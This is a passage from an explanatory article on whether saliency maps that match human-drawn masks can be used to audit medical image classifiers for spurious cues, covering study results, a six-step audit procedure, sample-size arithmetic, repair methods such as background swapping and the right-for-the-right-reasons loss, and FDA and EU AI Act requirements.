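Much of this probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose maps for one finding are always concentrated and maps for another are always diffuse. If flags for the first finding are mostly wrong at one hospital and mostly right at another, concentrated maps will predict mistakes at the first hospital and correct answers at the second, even if concentration is unrelated to correctness within each finding. The data fit this explanation fairly well, since the typical AUC of enrichment within a single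 finding was close to chance, at 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. The labels were also produced differently. Five radiologists had agreed on the labels in Hanoi, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the NIH flags counted as wrong were probably right.

Recalculating the detector's weights with labeled cases from each hospital didn't improve the detection of wrong flags, but it helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the AUC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use such cases to reset the model's thresholds. DenseNet-121 still ranked the patients well at Stanford, but with the NIH thresholds it detected only 0.8% of the cases of fluid in the lungs there, compared with 42.4% at the NIH, a drop that no saliency map would have revealed.

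The study tested only one way of summarising a map and used a very broad mask. A model that relied on a chest drain or a pacemaker would get a high enrichment, because both are inside the chest region. The researchers also didn't ask radiologists to use the maps, and a person might notice things in them that enrichment doesn't measure.

### One diagnosis or a whole model?

The three chest X-ray studies agree that a map in a plausible place isn't evidence that a single diagnosis is right, and hospitals shouldn't use it that way. The melanoma session is consistent with this, since the dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing well-placed maps but rejected it half an hour later.

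The studies disagree about whether the comparison can be used to judge a whole model. The dermatologist used the scores to do this, which Boggust and colleagues consider a success. Saporta's team advises against it because the map, rather than the model, may be at fault. Zain and colleagues take a position in between and would use an audit as one warning among others. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, maps for the same finding often changed at a new hospital, which might help detect that something is different there. But some maps became more concentrated and others less, so the change didn't show whether the model had become less reliable.

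The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because finding a background cue and finding a mistake are different tasks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 skin photos contain a ruler, that all 100 lesions are benign, and that the model answers "benign" because of the ruler. All 100 answers are correct, so an error detector would find no mistakes in these photos. If anything, it would learn to treat a map highlighting the ruler as a sign that the answer is correct. A dermatologist who saw the same 100 maps would treat them as a warning sign. The cue causes a mistake only when a malignant lesion appears next to a ruler, which in this example happens after the model is in use.

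The failure to flag individual mistakes is therefore weak evidence against using the comparison to audit a model. The maps in the three-site study may also have had little to reveal, because the models still ranked patients well at the other hospitals. On the findings each hospital shared with the NIH, DenseNet-121's average AUC fell from 0.857 at the NIH to 0.824 at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 at the NIH to 0.893 in Hanoi. A model that depended heavily on the NIH's own artefacts would probably have done much worse.

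The evidence for auditing whole medical models this way is also limited, consisting mainly of one dermatologist's reaction to one weak model. None of the four studies took medical models already known to rely on a naturally occurring cue and counted how many the comparison detected, so we don't know how often it would miss such a model.

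## How should the result count in the decision to deploy a model?

The score is useful for choosing which images to look at and which cues to test, and the decision to deploy should depend on those tests. A good score can't justify releasing a model, since nobody knows how often the comparison misses a faulty one. A low score may come from a wrong saliency map or from a background that is legitimate evidence, so it isn't enough to reject a model.

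It helps to write down in advance which result will lead to which decision. Without such a rule, people who look at maps can end up undecided, like the participants in the 2022 rating study who saw SmoothGrad maps, or they can decide based on an impression. The dermatologist who discarded the melanoma model may well have been right, but based that decision on the maps alone.

### From masks to a decision

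A developer can combine the precautions from the earlier experiments into six steps:

1. Write down where people will use the model and which context it may rely on. Then fix the human masks, the saliency method, the threshold and the rule for choosing which class to explain.
2. Compute the scores for the model, for a copy with random weights and, if possible, for several reference models. A good reference model has the same design but comes from training data in which the suspected cue doesn't predict the label.
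3. Split the images by class, by whether the prediction was right, and by any recorded detail of how someone took them, such as the hospital or the camera. Compare each group's score with its own chance level.
4. Look at the maps in the lowest-scoring groups, and at the lowest-scoring images overall, and work out what the salient regions have in common.
5. Run an intervention test on each suspected cue, with a control edit.
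6. Test the model on labeled images from the place of use, and calculate its accuracy for each group there.

If nobody suspects a cue yet, the reference models can be copies of the model from other training runs. Comparing the model with these copies won't reveal a cue they all share, but it will show how much the score varies by chance.

The last step is necessary even if the earlier steps find no problem. Delzer and Bender trained a network to recognise breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals, which differed slightly in colour. In the training data, 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network was right on 99.0% of the validation images, which had the same mix, but on only 55.3% of a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of hospital and tissue type. In the worst combination, it was right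 on 9.2%. The colour difference covers the whole image, including the tissue, so a human mask couldn't have separated it from the relevant region.

The findings from all six steps then lead to one of five decisions:

| What the developer finds | Decision |
|---|---|
| No group scores unusually low, editing plausible cues barely changes the output, and accuracy at the place of use is good enough in every important group | Release |
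| Some groups score low, but editing the salient background barely changes the output, and accuracy at the place of use is good enough | Release, with a note that the maps are probably misleading |
| The model relies on context that is also dependable at the place of use | Restricted use, only where that remains true |
| The model relies on a cue that won't hold in use, and the developer can retrain it | Repair, followed by new tests |
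| An important group still fails after repair, or nobody can test it | Rejection |

A small change in the model's output after a cue is removed is reassuring only if the developer has also added the cue to images of other classes. Otherwise, the model may have used a second cue when the first was removed.

Restricted use works only if someone can enforce the restriction. For instance, a clinic could have staff remove bandages before photographing a lesion. Cropping out a printed tag may bias the model's predictions. In the knee X-rays used by Koebler and colleagues, half of the healthy knees had a hospital tag, compared with 2.5% of the arthritic ones. If the two classes are equally common, 66% of the X-rays without a tag show arthritis (0.975 / 1.475). A network trained on them could therefore have learned that a missing tag suggests arthritis, and cropping every tag would push it towards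 predicting arthritis. The developer has to test the model on cropped images before relying on cropping.

### A rare cue in 300 images

Splitting the images into groups matters most when the cue is rare. Suppose a test set has 300 images, and 15 of them (5%) contain a cue. The most salient pixel is on the object in 80% of the ordinary images and in none of the 15. The average hit rate is

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 0% = 76%

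The 95% margin of error for a share p measured on n images is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.76 and n = 300, the margin is 4.8 percentage points. The cue lowered the average by only 4 points, so the developer can't distinguish this model from one with a hit rate of 80% on every image.

A test set of about 1,750 images would narrow the margin of error to 2 points, but this would help only if the developer knew that a clean model scores 80%. Clean models can differ by far more than 4 points, as the three smile classifiers did, so the developer couldn't use a 4-point gap to tell whether a model is clean, however precisely they measured it.

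Now suppose that the set has ten classes of 30 images each, and that all 15 images with the cue belong to one class:

| Group | Images | Pointing hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 300 | 228 | 76% |
| The nine classes without the cue | 270 | 216 | 80% |
| The class with the cue | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Images with the cue | 15 | 0 | 0% |

The affected class now stands out, and the developer can calculate its score without knowing about the cue. If the true hit rate in that class were 80%, the chance of 12 or fewer hits would be about 2 in a million. A developer who then looked through the 18 misses would see that most have something in common.

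Splitting by class is a sensible first choice because a cue that predicts the label is usually more common in some classes than in others. Splitting this way doesn't help if the cue is equally common in every class but looks different in each, like the coloured squares in the digit experiment. Splitting by hospital or camera might reveal such a cue.

Small groups have wide margins, however. With 30 images and a true hit rate of 80%, the margin is about 14 points, so a class that scores 68% may be normal. If only three images in the class had the cue, its expected score would be 72%, and the developer would probably miss the problem. Splitting the data into many groups also produces false alarms. Among 20 independent groups with nothing wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one falls outside its 95% range. A low score in one group is therefore a reason to score new images from that group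 before drawing a conclusion.

Sample size matters even more when testing accuracy, because the images a model is most likely to get wrong are the rare ones that break the pattern. In Delzer and Bender's validation sets, the rare combinations had two images each. A model that is right on only 22% of such images would still get both right about one time in 20. If a model gets 30 out of 30 right, its true accuracy on them is probably at least 90%. Showing that it is at least 99% would take about 300 images, all classified correctly. If there aren't enough of these images, the developer can add the cue to ordinary ones, though edited images are weaker evidence than real ones.

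### Penalising the wrong region

Once an intervention test has confirmed a cue, the most direct repair is to collect images that break the pattern and retrain the model. When that is impossible, a developer can change the training instead. One well-known approach is the "right for the right reasons" loss, which Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017. In the form given by Koebler and colleagues, it is

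L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + γ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here n indexes the images, k the classes and i the pixels. The first part is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, in which yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. In the second part, Aₙᵢ is 1 if pixel i is irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so A is the inverse of a human mask. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would affect the model's outputs. This part therefore pushes the derivative towards zero on the irrelevant pixels only. The third part keeps the model's weights θ small, and Koebler and colleagues switch it off by setting γ to 0.

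The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. On handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner, accuracy rose as the researchers increased λ to about 100,000. Above that, accuracy fell sharply because the penalty outweighed the correct labels.

The loss works only if the cue and the object are in different places. In the digit experiments by Yang and colleagues, a network trained with the loss reached 99.0% test accuracy when the cue was a grey patch at the edge, but only 0.1%, the same as an ordinary network, when the cue was the digit's colour. A digit's colour and shape are in the same pixels, so a penalty on locations can hardly separate them.

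### Can a vision-language model supply the corrections?

The loss needs a map of irrelevant pixels for each image, which is slow work for a doctor. Koebler and colleagues have a vision-language model draw these maps from a short description of each class:

1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because cues tend to be easier to learn than the real task. Of the knee X-rays selected in this way, 56% had a tag, compared with 25% in a random selection.
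2. Compute a saliency map for each image and divide its positive values into clusters, seven per image for the medical data.
3. Give GPT-4o the image, the clusters and the description of the class, and ask whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second call turns the reply into a yes or no.
4. Mark the irrelevant clusters in A, and train the classifier further with the loss.

They tested this on the knee X-rays and on photos of skin lesions. In the photos, half of the benign lesions but only ten of 1,800 malignant ones had a coloured bandage nearby. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of class and cue. The table gives the average accuracy over the groups and the accuracy in the worst group. The results after repair are averages over seven runs.

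| | Knee: average | Knee: worst group | Skin: average | Skin: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 58.8% | 3.0% | 74.0% | 23.0% |
| Vision-language corrections | 59.5% | 19.1% | 74.9% | 44.6% |
| Training on equal-sized groups | 48.7% | 34.6% | 63.8% | 50.9% |
| Retraining only the last layer on balanced data | 57.1% | 2.6% | 68.7% | 17.7% |

The corrections were the only repair in the table that helped the worst groups without lowering average accuracy. Koebler and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, which is fair when comparing methods, but neither classifier would be fit for release. The repaired knee model still misclassifies four out of five images in its worst group. Training on equal-sized groups helped that group more, but left average accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

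Better corrections might not improve the results much. GPT-5 correctly flagged every cluster that contained part of a tag, while GPT-4o flagged 87%, but switching to GPT-5 raised the gain in the worst knee group only from 16 to 20 percentage points. The prompts also named the cues, listing the letters R and L for the knee images and adhesive bandages for the skin images. The experiment therefore shows that the method can reduce reliance on a known cue, but it provides little evidence about cues that nobody has found.

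### Swapping backgrounds during training

When the cue is scenery, the developer can break the pattern artificially. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) train a small network to separate objects from their backgrounds, fill the hole each object leaves, and paste the objects onto other backgrounds throughout the classifier's training. For the Waterbirds dataset, they trained the small network with rough masks for only 287 images, drawn on a 16-by-16 grid.

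In their hardest test on this dataset, every training photo showed a water bird on water or a land bird on land. An ordinary network was 33.4% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background, while background swapping reached 92.2%. An earlier method that used exact masks for all the training images reached 79.1%. Methods that give more weight to rare combinations did no better than ordinary training, because the training set had none.

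The gains on other data varied. On images of dogs with different backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 51.3% to 64.3% in the hardest setting but stayed at about 89% in the easiest. On a new set of vehicle images, it rose from 9.5% to 87.2%. None of these datasets consists of ordinary photos. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto backgrounds, and the other two are synthetic. Waterbirds may favour the method in particular, because the method's training images look like the test images. A developer should check the result on unedited photos from the place where the model will be used.

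Masks that were too small did much more harm than masks that were too large, presumably because they left parts of the bird in the background. The best mask for repairing a model may therefore work poorly for auditing it, because a wide margin can hide a cue right next to the object.

Replacing the classifier with a general-purpose model doesn't reliably solve the problem. On Waterbirds, CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5%. Qwen3-VL, from 2025, reached 70.6% with a prompt to ignore the background. However, CLIP did better than background swapping on the hardest dog images, with 79.9%, so the developer has to test such a model on the task in question.

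### No repair works everywhere

Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study compares five ways of correcting a finished model. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each rare combination. Two of the methods don't use explanations:

- DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO trains the whole network further and gives more weight to groups with a high loss.

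The other three do:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD edits each image until the model changes its answer, and asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.

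The table shows worst-group accuracy when the developer knows which images contain the cue. In the first three datasets, half the images in one class contain the cue, and the other class has a 98% to 2% split.

| Task and cue | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 14.3% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
| Blond hair; gender | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
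| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) had the highest average group accuracy in six of the study's nine dataset versions, but in one version of the tissue data it lowered the worst group's accuracy. Its teacher was a second model trained on balanced data, which a developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have. A person could replace the teacher, but would have to make 4,000 judgments to check four edited versions of each of 1,000 images. Of the four tasks, only the watermark task involves a background cue, and the best method improved accuracy far more there than in the other three.

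The remaining four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by clustering saliency maps, but automatic clustering almost never produced usable ones. Sorting the clusters by hand worked for five of the nine versions, and even then the labels could be poor. In one version of the smile data, the method put 30 images into a rare group, but only 20% of them belonged there. On the hair-colour photos, it grouped people by background colour instead of gender. This grouping was a failure for the repair, but it would be a useful lead in an audit, since the background may have been a second cue.

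The small validation sets made it hard to choose the best version of a repaired model. On the same version of the smile data, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with the correct cue labels and 40.8% with the faulty ones, although correct labels shouldn't make a repair worse. Delzer and Bender think such fluctuations most likely come from choosing settings with only two validation images per rare group.

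*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) doesn't use cue labels. It searches images that the model has not seen for internal features shared by images that belong to different classes but receive the same prediction. It then retrains the last layer so that these features no longer predict the label. Because it works with internal features, it isn't limited to cues in a particular place. But it learns from the model's mistakes, so it will have little to learn from if the new images repeat the cue and the model classifies nearly all of them correctly.

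### Why does a repaired model need a different test?

If the training penalised saliency outside the mask, a higher alignment score afterwards mostly shows that the penalty reduced that saliency, and the model may still be using the background cue.

A network can rely on a tag even when the penalty is zero. Suppose it adds 5 points to the score for "healthy" whenever the tag's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above 0.5. If the brightness is 0.9, a tiny change in it doesn't affect the score, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. Erasing the tag still lowers the score by 5 points. Real networks are rarely this abrupt, but the loss doesn't rule out such behaviour.

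The knee and skin experiments show the risk of judging a repair by its maps alone. Koebler and colleagues showed maps from before and after the repair to 18 people with a data science background who were familiar with medical images. In 86% of cases, the participants found that the later maps matched their expectations better, even though worst-group accuracy was 19.1% for the knees and 44.6% for the skin lesions. Better maps aren't always misleading, since alignment and accuracy rose together on the digits with grey patches, but a developer can tell which case applies only by checking the accuracy figures.

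The new test should measure something that the repair didn't directly optimise. If the repair was a saliency penalty, the developer can add the cue to images of other classes and remove it from images that have it, then compare the changes in output with those measured before the repair. If the repair was background swapping, test images with pasted backgrounds are too similar to the training images, so real photos of unusual combinations of object and background are better. A different saliency method may still suggest what to investigate, but it can't replace these tests.

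The images should be new as well, because any images used to choose λ or to decide when to stop training will make the repair look more effective than it is. With 100 images in a group, as in the knee test set, the margin of error for accuracy is at most about 10 percentage points. That is small enough to reject a model that scores 19%, but too large to distinguish 90% from 95%. The developer should also repeat the search for other cues, since a model that can no longer use a tag may rely more on another cue.

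### Do regulators require the comparison?

Neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to compare a model's explanations with human ones.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends what to submit when seeking permission to sell a medical device that uses AI, including descriptions of the training and test data and results for relevant groups of patients. FDA guidance isn't binding, and a final version can differ from the draft, so a company should check which version is current when it applies.

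The AI Act is binding law and entered into force in August 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and their providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases and to consider the setting in which people will use the system. Many medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk, but a program that sorts holiday photos does not. These duties start later than other parts of the Act, on dates that depend on the type of system.

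A developer could submit explanation alignment as supporting evidence under either text, but accuracy for each group, measured on data from the intended setting, is much closer to what both texts call for.
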